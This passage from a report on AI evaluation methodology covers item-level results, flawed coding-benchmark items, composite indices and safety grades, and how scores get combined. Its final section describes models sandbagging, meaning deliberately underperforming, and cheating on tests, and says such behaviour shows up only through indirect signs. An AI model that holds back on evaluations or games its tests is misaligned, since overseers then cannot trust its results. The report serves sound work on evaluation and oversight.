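A model may answer the same question differently each time, so an answer that goes from right to wrong between versions may have changed by chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 public test questions 50 times each, which produced 135,000 answers.

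They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test, corrected for the number of questions, made chance an unlikely explanation. To check this procedure, they randomly reassigned the answers between the two versions 1,000 times. For every pairing of upgrade and test, at least 95 per cent of these trials produced no false alarms.

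| Upgrade | Test | Change in mean (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
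| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. In the six comparisons where the average rose, performance became reliably worse on 4.4 to 8.3 per cent of the questions. A customer who chose upgrades by their average alone would have accepted those losses without seeing them.

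Xu and Wu also kept every answer, so they could re-mark the instruction test with more tolerance for formatting. When they did, the 3.9-point drop after the latest upgrade shrank to 0.04 points. Someone with only the two averages could not have discovered that the drop came mostly from the model getting worse at exact formatting.

Their data also show that item-level results from a single run are a weak guide to which items got worse. They drew one answer at random for each question and model, and found 175 cases across the nine comparisons in which a right answer became a wrong one. Only 87 of these were reliable declines. The newer model was reliably better on eight, and the rest showed no reliable change. There were 202 reliable declines in all, so the single answers missed more than half of them. If the 40 breaks in the medicines example came from one run of each version, many of them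 could be due to chance, although 30 of them would be unlikely to fall in one small category by chance.

When testers run each item several times, pick out the worst-looking items, and measure the damage on the same runs, they exaggerate the decline, because items that scored badly by chance are more likely to be picked. Reynolds suggests using half of the runs to select the items and the other half to measure them.

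The percentages in the table probably overstate how much results on an ordinary test would change. Xu and Wu screened eleven tests and kept the three with enough questions that the models got right only some of the time. Well-known tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro failed the screening because the models got most of their questions right either almost always or almost never. The data also come from one company's models, and none of the three tests measures safety. Still, the results show that widely used commercial models can reliably get worse on some questions while their average rises.

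A model's answers can also shift without any upgrade. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of random made-up words in front of test questions and compared the results with those for the questions alone. They tested eight models on four tests and subtracted an estimate of the movement that chance alone would cause. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro was unchanged to one decimal place, but its accuracy on individual questions moved by 4.3 points on average, and its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. For Mistral Large 3 on a graduate-level science test, the average fell by 3.0 points and accuracy on the worst-hit tenth fell by 53.2 points.

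Across all 32 pairings of model and test, the median net change was about 0.7 points, and the median movement per question was about four points after the correction for chance. Reynolds gives 6.8 points for the same experiment, apparently without that correction. The tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, and more reasoning reduced the effect somewhat.

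The worst-affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model's results were on average uncorrelated with those in another's, and the lists of worst-affected questions overlapped only slightly more than random lists would. A developer therefore can't use another company's results to work out where its own model's results will be fragile, and needs a record for each model.

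### How a broken part disappears from the total

A collapse in one category barely moves the mean if that category is a small share of the test. When a category makes up a share *w* of the items and its score falls by *d*, the mean falls by *w* × *d*. The medicines category is five per cent of its test, so its 60-point fall lowers the mean by three points. An average gain of just over three points on the other items would cancel this out.

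An experiment on an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, shows the same effect in working software. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) wrote 238 checks for an agent that handles food and drink orders, grouped by the part of the program each check examines. They then broke one part at a time and reran the checks.

| Part broken | Checks on that part | Fall in that part's score (points) | Fall in the total (points) |
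|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for out-of-scope requests | 11 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| Detection of the customer's intent | 20 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Escalation of difficult cases | 16 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Scan for hostile input | 19 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Rewording of requests | 15 | 80.0 | 5.9 |
| Splitting a request into steps | 11 | 90.9 | 5.9 |
| Recognition of products | 21 | 95.2 | 26.5 |

For six of the seven faults, the faulty part's own score fell by 25 to 91 points, while the total fell by 1.7 to 5.9. For example, when the scan for hostile input let everything through, 12 of its 19 checks failed and no other group changed. Those 12 failures are five per cent of the 238 checks, which an engineer could mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. Breaking product recognition, the seventh fault, made checks fail throughout the program because many other parts depend on it.

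Zhang et al. acknowledge that their choice of checks guaranteed part of this result, because a check written for one component should fail when that component breaks. The more informative finding is that the other groups of checks mostly held steady, so the pattern of failures pointed to the fault. The seven faults were artificial, and the tests did not call the language model, which made the tests exactly repeatable, unlike most tests of a model's abilities. The researchers deliberately left the agent's safety code intact, so the experiment doesn't show how a fault there would appear.

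A mean also leaves out topics that have no items. The ordering agent passed all 238 checks before the experiment, but four of its 23 groups, including the choice of tools and memory, had no checks. The researchers' software labels such a group as uncovered instead of giving it a full score. A developer can do the same in a model report by listing the topics it considered relevant and the number of questions on each, including zeros.

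### The argument for publishing item-level results

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) made the general case well before these experiments, in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. They used the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy, but misclassified 34.5 per cent of women with darker skin and 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin. They added that the same program's accuracy would be much higher on a test made up only of light-skinned faces. A mean therefore depends on the choice of test items as well as on the system.

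They also discussed a breast-cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall, yet missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might replace its radiologists. The case-by-case results suggest that it would do better to use both the radiologists and the system.

Burnell and colleagues recommended breaking results down by features likely to affect performance, designing tests that vary those features systematically, and publishing each system's result on each item along with information about the item. Few researchers did so. They cited a 2018 analysis in which only four per cent of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. Burnell and colleagues blamed short page limits, a culture of leaderboards, and researchers' fears that others would find flaws in their systems or publish first.

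Burnell and colleagues also warned that breaking results into small groups can produce patterns that are only artefacts of the data. In the study of GPT upgrades, for example, accuracy in military science fell from 54.5 per cent with GPT-5.4 to 27.0 per cent with GPT-5.5, but that category had just four questions. Xu and Wu asked each one 50 times, so the fall on those four questions is well measured. However, it is very weak evidence about the model's knowledge of military science, because four other questions might have given the opposite result. Burnell and colleagues advised choosing the categories in advance, using many varied items and correcting for the number of comparisons.

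Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argued that publishing item-level data should be the default wherever law and ethics allow. Its authors built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry holds the original question, the exact input the model received, the test settings, the response and its scores in a common format.

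Researchers can use an archive of item-level results from many models to test the questions themselves. Designers of school examinations have long calculated an item's discrimination, the correlation between the mark on that item and the score on the rest of the test. Strong candidates do better than weak ones on a good question, so the correlation is positive. If the correlation is near zero or negative, the question may be ambiguous, have the wrong answer in the key, or measure something unrelated to the rest of the test.

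OpenEval applied this analysis to 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, using results from 66 models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. On two others it was near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. The same analysis of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, found fewer weak questions, as its designers had intended, but also many that had become so easy that they no longer separated current models. A developer could not run this analysis with only its own model's results, because discrimination compares models.

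Another of their analyses suggests that a test can measure the wrong thing. One task in the bAbI test set is supposed to measure simple deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong. If the task measured deduction, the groups should reflect how hard the reasoning was, but they matched the answers instead. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently favoured particular animals, perhaps because a wolf is a plausible thing to fear, and their average scores partly reflected that preference.

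These methods flag questions for inspection but don't prove them faulty. The statistics also require independent test-takers, and many AI models aren't independent because they share training data or descend from one another. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis with 122 models, leaving out one developer's models at a time, and the estimates hardly changed. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the models independent.

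### Broken questions in two coding tests

Errors in a test's items carry over into its average score. SWE-bench, a test released in 2023, asks models to repair real faults reported in 12 open-source projects. Each problem comes with two sets of automatic checks. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other should pass both before and after the repair, to show that the repair broke nothing else. The model sees the fault report and the code but not the checks.

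Some of these checks rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI asked experienced engineers to screen 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified, and developers routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

A new audit found flaws that the screening had missed. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found flawed checks in at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems. That is 16 per cent of the whole test, so a model could have lost up to 16 percentage points for correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, also described the test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had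 entered models' training data. The company recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

The engineers needed o3's results on each problem over repeated runs, since they could not have chosen which problems to examine from the average score alone. Because they examined only problems that o3 tended to fail, they could find checks that reject good repairs but would mostly miss checks that accept bad ones. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to those 138 problems, not to the other 362.

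Within eight months, the best models' score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In July 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit that used models' attempts and failure records to find suspect problems, and it judged about 30 per cent of the problems to be broken. If that share holds for the public problems, only about 70 per cent of them are sound, so a score of 80.3 per cent must include at least ten points from broken problems. A model might pass a broken problem because the checks are too lenient or because it has seen the solution.

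OpenAI uses progress in coding as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks severe risks. A check that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, which is falsely reassuring when the safety claim is that the model is below a threshold. The invented company's model got 76 questions wrong. If the answer key was mistaken on seven of those, the true score is 131 out of 200, or 65.5 per cent, and the model is above the threshold. A few experts could check the 76 answers by hand in perhaps a few days, which is little work given the decision that depends on the result.

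### Leaked questions and dangerous questions

One objection to publishing test items is that later models may be trained on the questions and answers, because developers collect training data from the internet. A model trained on an item can recall the answer, and its score then no longer measures ability.

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows that the danger is real, but withholding the results would not have prevented it. The test's tasks came from public software projects, so the bugs and their fixes were online before the test existed. Publishing models' answers adds less risk when the questions are already public than when they are private, because a file of correct responses to private questions would serve as an answer key.

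The OpenEval paper responds that openness also helps prevent leaks. A developer that knows which questions are in a test can remove them from its training data, and outsiders with item-level results can look for signs that it did not. This protection depends partly on the developer's willingness to filter its data, so the paper also proposes withholding part of each test, delaying publication, or limiting access to researchers who register and accept conditions. It concedes that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

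A developer can check for leaks by keeping part of a test secret. Suppose it publishes 150 questions and withholds 50 comparable ones. If a later model gets 80 per cent right on the published questions and 60 per cent on the secret ones, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The likely explanations are that the published questions leaked or that the secret ones were harder. Assigning questions to the two sets at random makes the second explanation less likely.

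Some test items are dangerous to publish because people could misuse them. A good question about faults in the production of a pathogen may show a reader how to avoid them. Attackers could reuse disguised requests that got past a model's safeguards until the developer fixed the weakness. The OpenEval paper discusses privacy and licensing but not this kind of hazard, and not all of its remedies would work here. Delaying publication protects a test from leaks while the developer is using it, but instructions for growing a pathogen are just as dangerous two years later.

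| What the developer releases | What outsiders can check | Protection against leaks | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items and answers at once | Everything | Little | None |
| All items and answers after a delay | Everything, but late | Good until publication | Only for hazards that fade, such as a weakness since repaired |
| Some items, with the rest withheld | The quality of the published items, and signs of leaks | Good for the withheld items | Good if the developer withholds every dangerous item |
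| Marks and topic labels without the text | Changes between versions, weak topics and persistent failures | Good | Good if the labels are not too specific |
| Everything, to vetted reviewers only | Everything, though the public must trust the reviewers | Good if the reviewers keep it secure | Good if the reviewers keep it secure |

Developers should publish marks for individual questions, without the question text, more often than they do. A file listing each question's number, its broad topic and each model version's mark would let anyone repeat all the calculations in the medicines example. But finding a broken question or a wrong answer key requires reading the question. For dangerous subjects, a developer can therefore publish the marks and give the text to a few outside specialists. European rules fall in between, calling for samples of a model's inputs and outputs.

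Even marks can reveal too much if the topics are narrow. If a table showed that a model fails at most steps of making a weapon but excels at one, an attacker would know which step to use it for. Broader topics reduce this risk but hide some of the differences that a reviewer wants to see. Reynolds accepts that some data are too sensitive to release and names secure test environments, independent auditors and detailed derived data as alternatives. His standard is whether someone can still check the developer's particular claim.

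Cost is a weaker objection, because the developer has already paid for the model's answers and only has to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared archive for many companies is a larger and continuing expense, and OpenEval acknowledges that such an archive needs long-term funding.

### When a mean is enough

A mean is enough when the claim it supports doesn't depend on the differences between items that it leaves out. For example, a company may want a model to sort thousands of similar invoices, where every mistake costs about the same to correct. If the test invoices are a random sample of the real ones, the mean estimates the company's error rate, and it matters little which invoices the model got wrong. Few safety claims are like this, because some failures do far more harm than others and attackers choose their requests deliberately.

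Averages also work well for ranking systems when single marks are unreliable. Waxell's *AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells software for monitoring agents, relays an analysis by Alan Mishler of the company TensorZero. Mishler used language models to mark the work of AI agents. In a word-guessing game, the correlation between these marks and the true quality was only 0.41 for single outputs, but it rose to 0.96 for each agent's average. In another setting, the averages picked the better of two agents 97 per cent of the time, though this fell to 64 per cent in the two hardest settings. Random errors in the marks cancel out over many outputs but not in a single one, so the same marks would be a poor basis for deciding whether to block a particular action.

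Very high and very low scores also leave little room for hidden patterns. A score of 100 per cent means every answer is right. If 990 of 1,000 answers are right, a category of 50 questions cannot score below 80 per cent, even if it contains all ten mistakes, but a category of ten questions could score zero. A reader who knows the size of a category can work out its worst possible score from the mean. This doesn't help with the invented company's test, because a score of 62 per cent is compatible with any number of right answers, from zero to 50, on the 50 questions about the step at which amateurs fail.

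## Combining different capabilities and risks into one index

The invented company's average combines answers to questions about one subject, while a composite index combines tests of different things, such as coding, chemistry and resistance to misuse, into one number or grade. Whoever builds the index chooses the tests, puts their results on a common scale, decides how much each one counts, picks a rule for combining them, and sometimes converts the total into a grade. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first, even when every test result stays the same.

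### From nine tests to one number

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted Intelligence Index that compares AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). Each category counts for 25 per cent.

Most of the nine tests produce percentages, but a test of long office projects produces an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings indicates how often one should beat the other. To include this rating in the index, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rise of 100 Elo points then adds five percentage points to the rescaled result. Because the test has a weight of 15 per cent, the index rises by 0.75 points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same rise would add 1.5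 points, so the divisor acts as a second weight.

Putting results on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent. Reynolds points out that a 0.05 gain on a legal test and a 0.05 gain on a quantitative test may represent quite different amounts of improvement, even if both tests run from zero to one. A gain on one test also may not make up for a failure on the other, such as when a legal assistant is good with numbers but cites a case that can't be found.

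Giving every component of an index equal weight is itself a judgement, because it assumes that they all matter equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, raises this objection to a proposed measure of general intelligence that weights ten mental abilities at 10 per cent each. A system that scores 90 on processing speed and zero on long-term memory gets nine points for its speed, although it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. Under Reynolds's illustrative weights, speed would contribute 5.4 points. These weights come partly from research on human intelligence, which may not carry over to AI. Reynolds therefore wants developers to publish the equally weighted score as well, and to show how much the total changes under different weights.

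### Two models with the same average

Compensation occurs when a high score in one area offsets a low score in another. Suppose the invented developer tests the safeguards of two models with harmful requests about fraud, harassment, malware and biological weapons. Model A refuses 90% of the requests in each of the first three categories but only 30% of those about biological weapons, while Model B refuses 75% in every category. Both models average 75%, but A helps with 70% of the requests about biological weapons and B with 25%.

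| Combining rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 90 | 75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | about 68 | 75 |
| Mean with the weapons score counted twice | 66 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 75 |
| Weakest result | 30 | 75 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats several of these rules as members of one family, the power mean, ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. Lowering *p* reduces how much a high score can make up for a low one.

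According to the paper, using the lowest score as the total is usually too sparse a measure to be practical, because the total changes only when the lowest score does. If the developer had raised A's first three scores from 60 to 90, A's total would have stayed at 30.

Counting the weapons score twice exposes A's weakness only because that weakness is in weapons. If A had scored 30 on fraud and 90 on weapons, the double weight would have raised its total to 78, above B's.

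None of these rules shows that B is safe. If the developer's threshold requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of requests about biological weapons, both models fail regardless of their results on fraud.

### Stating the combining rule openly

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe evaluation scores as perishable knowledge claims, which hold within a certain scope and for a limited time. They want each score to carry a label stating the strength of the evidence, the conditions under which the score applies and an expiry date. They also want anyone who combines scores to state the rule they used, instead of using the arithmetic mean without saying so.

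Their method sorts a model's scores from best to worst and assigns weights by position. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the lowest score, equal weights give the mean, and putting it all on the first gives the highest score. A "pessimism" setting shows where a set of weights lies in this range, from 0 for the highest score to 1 for the lowest. With weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the setting is about 0.67 and model A scores 66. These weights would emphasise A's low score in whichever of the four categories it occurred, whereas the double weight on weapons emphasises only that category.

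Gilda and Gilda recommend using the weakest result as the combined score by default when a failure in one respect undermines the value of another. They apply this to safety and helpfulness, since a helpful suggestion to commit a crime is still unsafe. The argument is strong for dangerous requests, because a clear and accurate explanation of how to grow a pathogen is a worse failure than a poor one, yet an index that averages helpfulness with safety would give the model credit for it. For separate abilities, such as performance in English and in Spanish, Gilda and Gilda accept rules that let one result add to the other.

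They tested how much the rule matters using HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University. Across 54 models and ten tests, the five models with the highest means and the five with the highest minimums had no model in common. Part of this difference comes from poor rescaling. Translation, which often set the minimum, is scored with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, so a score of 0.26 doesn't mean that 26 per cent of the translations were right. On a smaller leaderboard without that problem, with 22 models and five tests, the two rankings agreed more closely, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still dropped from fifth by mean to twelfth by minimum because of a low mathematics score. Both leaderboards mostly measure ability, so they cannot show that ranking by the weakest result identifies safer models.

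The weakest result also depends on how many tests a developer runs. Suppose a model's true score is 75 on every test and chance shifts each measured score by about three points. The lowest of four measured scores will average about 72, and the lowest of ten about 70. A developer that runs more tests would therefore look slightly worse, which discourages thorough testing unless the rule allows for sampling error.

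Pass marks avoid this problem if each one allows for error in its own test. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses them to evaluate advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. A proposed action must pass checks on record, evidence, understanding of the hazard, authority and physical consequences. An action that fails any check gets no total, and only those that pass them all are compared on usefulness. "Hold" or "escalate" counts as a proper answer when the evidence is poor. Someone still has to set and defend each pass mark, and the first release covers only two plant profiles.

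Improving a model on one safety measure can worsen it on another, which makes a single total particularly hard to interpret. If an index averages the share of harmful requests answered with the share of harmless requests refused, a model that refuses everything scores 50, and so does a model that refuses nothing. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of safeguards in national security and public safety, reports risk and over-refusal separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but a high over-refusal score of 21.80. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused fewer harmless requests but gave much riskier answers to harmful ones. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index for how well models balance the two. Its readers will need both component scores to tell whether a model answers too many harmful requests or refuses too many harmless ones.

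Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested 28 AI companions for *CompanionBench* and published a capability score and the penalties for harmful habits alongside the net result. On the net result alone, a warm reply that flatters the user could score the same as a restrained one that helps.

### Rankings that change without a new result

Some builders avoid rescaling scores by using only how each test ranks the models. They then face the same problem as an election in which every voter ranks the candidates. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem on this problem to such benchmarks. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. For benchmarks, the conditions are these: if every test places model X above model Y, the overall ranking does too;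 no single test dictates the result; and the overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tests order those two.

Suppose an index ranks models by their average place on five tests. Model X beats model Y on three tests and loses on the other two, so X leads with an average of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. The index's builder then adds model Z, which finishes last on the three tests X won and between Y and X on the other two. X's average place is now 1.8 and Y's remains 1.6, so Y leads even though neither X nor Y has taken a new test.

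Averaging the scores themselves avoids this, because Z's results don't enter the averages of X and Y. But this method requires the common scale that Reynolds questions, and the problem returns if the builder rescales each test using the best and worst models' scores.

Averages also depend on the choice of tests. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) warns that the leading system on a language benchmark may rank first because of a few outlying tasks. For example, one model might score 70 on four tests and 95 on a fifth, averaging 75, while another scores 73 on the same four and 75 on the fifth, averaging 73.4. The first model leads, but would trail if the fifth test were removed. A developer that chooses its tests after seeing the results can therefore determine which model ranks first.

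Arrow's theorem applies to ranking methods that must work for every possible set of results, so it doesn't rule out every ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for structure in real benchmarks that would make consistent rankings possible. In one structure known from voting theory, the models fit on a line, say from fast to accurate, and each measure has a best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Majority voting among the measures then cannot produce a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Another option is to accept a partial ranking, which can leave two models unranked relative to each other because each is better at something.

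### What a common factor can predict

Combining tests into one index is reasonable when their results rise and fall together. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and science, the tests share a common factor, and a combined score estimates that factor better than any single test does.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the statistical method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and one two units above it about 88. The method fits these values to all the known scores together. It can compare models that took different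 tests, as long as enough tests overlap, and taking a harder test does not by itself lower a model's estimated capability.

Suppose scores on any two of nine tests correlate at 0.5 across models. If one common factor explains all of that correlation, a single test correlates with the factor at about 0.71, while the average of all nine correlates with it at about 0.95. An index is therefore well suited to questions about general progress, such as the pace of development that METR estimated from Anthropic's index.

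The same arithmetic shows why an index can't support a claim about one danger. A correlation of 0.71 leaves half of the variance on the single test unexplained. If models' scores on a test of weapons knowledge have a standard deviation of 15 points, then even if we knew the common factor perfectly, our prediction of a model's score would have a 95 per cent margin of about 21 points either way. An index might predict a score of 55 for the invented company's next model, but the true score could plausibly be between 34 and 76, above or below the threshold of 65.

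An index of ability is even less informative about tendencies. In the experiment with phone-operating models, the correlation was so weak that knowing a model's ability would narrow the uncertainty about how safely it chooses by only about three per cent. An index can still serve as a warning, because a jump in a model's general ability gives its developer good reason to rerun the tests for each specific danger.

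### How a new version changed the Artificial Analysis index

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index with 63 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). When version 4.3 of the index was released in September, the same model scored 51. Between the two scores, Artificial Analysis had dropped a science test on which the best models had little room left to improve and added harder tasks. Someone who compared the scores without checking the version might conclude that the model had become much worse.

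The revisions also changed how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compared with its rivals. Under version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second, four points ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 replaced tests that carried only 15 per cent of the weight. Astra and Fable 5.1 then tied at 53, six points ahead of Sol. On the new version of a test of command-line work, Astra scored 59.1 per cent, Fable 52.0 and Sol 39.9. That test carries 10 per cent of the weight, so it accounts for about 1.9 points of Astra's lead over Sol.

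The company had good reasons for these changes. It wanted more realistic tasks, and it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40 to 45 per cent to make the index harder to game. But updating the index to keep up with the best models makes scores from different versions incomparable, so a developer that cites it in a safety claim has to state the version and compare only models scored on that version.

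None of the tests in version 4.3 measures resistance to dangerous requests. One component measures how often a model avoids inventing an answer, but its weight is five per cent, so a 30-point gain on the command-line test would cancel a 60-point fall in that component. The office automation test gives a model zero for any task in which it breaks a guardrail, but the test score averages that zero with the results of 656 other tasks.

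### AILuminate's safety grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists twelve kinds of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, defamation and intellectual property violations. The benchmark sends prompts to a chatbot, and other AI models flag responses that break the benchmark's rules. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

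Most of the grades are relative. The comparison is with a reference system, which MLCommons makes up from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MLCommons gives these cut-offs:

| Grade | Responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
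| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts for each of the twelve hazards, and the reference system breaks the rules 20 times on each, or 240 times in all. A new chatbot breaks them four times on each of eleven hazards and 70 times on weapons. Its total is 114, less than half of 240, so its overall grade is Very Good. But on weapons it has 3.5 times as many violations as the reference system, so its grade for that hazard is Poor.

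The separate grades for each hazard would reveal this, but a buyer may not see them. MLCommons lets companies advertise a system's top-level grade if they also state the language, the benchmark's name and version, the system, and the date they retrieved the result. Requiring the lowest hazard grade as well would add a few words to the advertisement.

A relative grade cannot replace a threshold either. "Good" means a system is about as safe as the reference system, which might still break the rules once in 50 prompts. If MLCommons picked a safer reference system, a chatbot's grade could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same.

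### The Future of Life Institute's company grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), whereas AILuminate grades systems. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer graded only some of the domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

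| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
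| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's overall C+ is an average that includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. A company can therefore offset weak planning for a catastrophe by publishing more information. If the institute left out existential safety, Anthropic's overall grade would rise to a B-. If it used each company's lowest grade instead of the average, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would all get an F. Companies could then no longer make up for poor planning with openness, but the index would also hide the differences between Meta and Mistral.

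Converting scores to letter grades adds more distortion. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in the text of its results. The table is right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, yet it got the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower.

Choosing indicators involves judging what responsible companies do. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who opposes such a ban might regard the second as a political test. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report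 Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, which may explain some of its low grades but hardly explains why it has no published safety framework.

Small differences in rank are not very reliable. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades equal or beat Z.ai's in every domain, yet its overall score is 0.01 lower, presumably because the same letter can cover different underlying numbers. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one reviewer's opinion decided the order.

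## How counting rules and test conditions change a score

An index combines scores from separate tests, and each score may already combine events that have little in common. The invented company's 76 failures include ten refusals, and might also include four timeouts, three answers the marking software could not read and three questions that never reached the model because the connection broke. Only the other 56 would be wrong answers, which suggest that the model lacks knowledge.

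If the company left out the 20 questions without a usable answer, the score would be 124 out of 180, or 68.9 per cent. If the model had answered all 20 correctly, the score would have been 72 per cent. Both figures are above the company's threshold of 65 per cent.

### What a failure can mean

| Outcome | What happened | What it means for a claim that the model lacks an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model tried and got it wrong | Supports the claim, for the tools and time it had |
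| Refusal | The model declined | Evidence about safeguards, not about ability |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model could have succeeded but held back | Undermines the claim, and casts doubt on its other low scores |
| Cheating | The model broke the rules of the test to get the result | Leaves open whether it could have succeeded honestly |
| Timeout | The model reached a limit on time or length | Supports the claim only for users with the same limit |
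| Crash | The software or the connection failed | No evidence |
| Unreadable answer | The marking software found no answer | No evidence until someone reads it |
| Grader error | A right answer got a wrong mark, or the reverse | Misleading until someone corrects it |

A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on one wording of one request. The model may still give the answer when the request is worded differently, or it may have been unable to answer anyway. To find out whether it could answer, the company would have to repeat its ten refused questions on a version of the model that does not refuse.

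Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the hardest outcome to count because it looks like an ordinary wrong answer. Testers have to rely on indirect signs, such as a model doing much worse on dangerous topics than on harmless ones of similar difficulty, or mentioning in its written reasoning that it is holding back.

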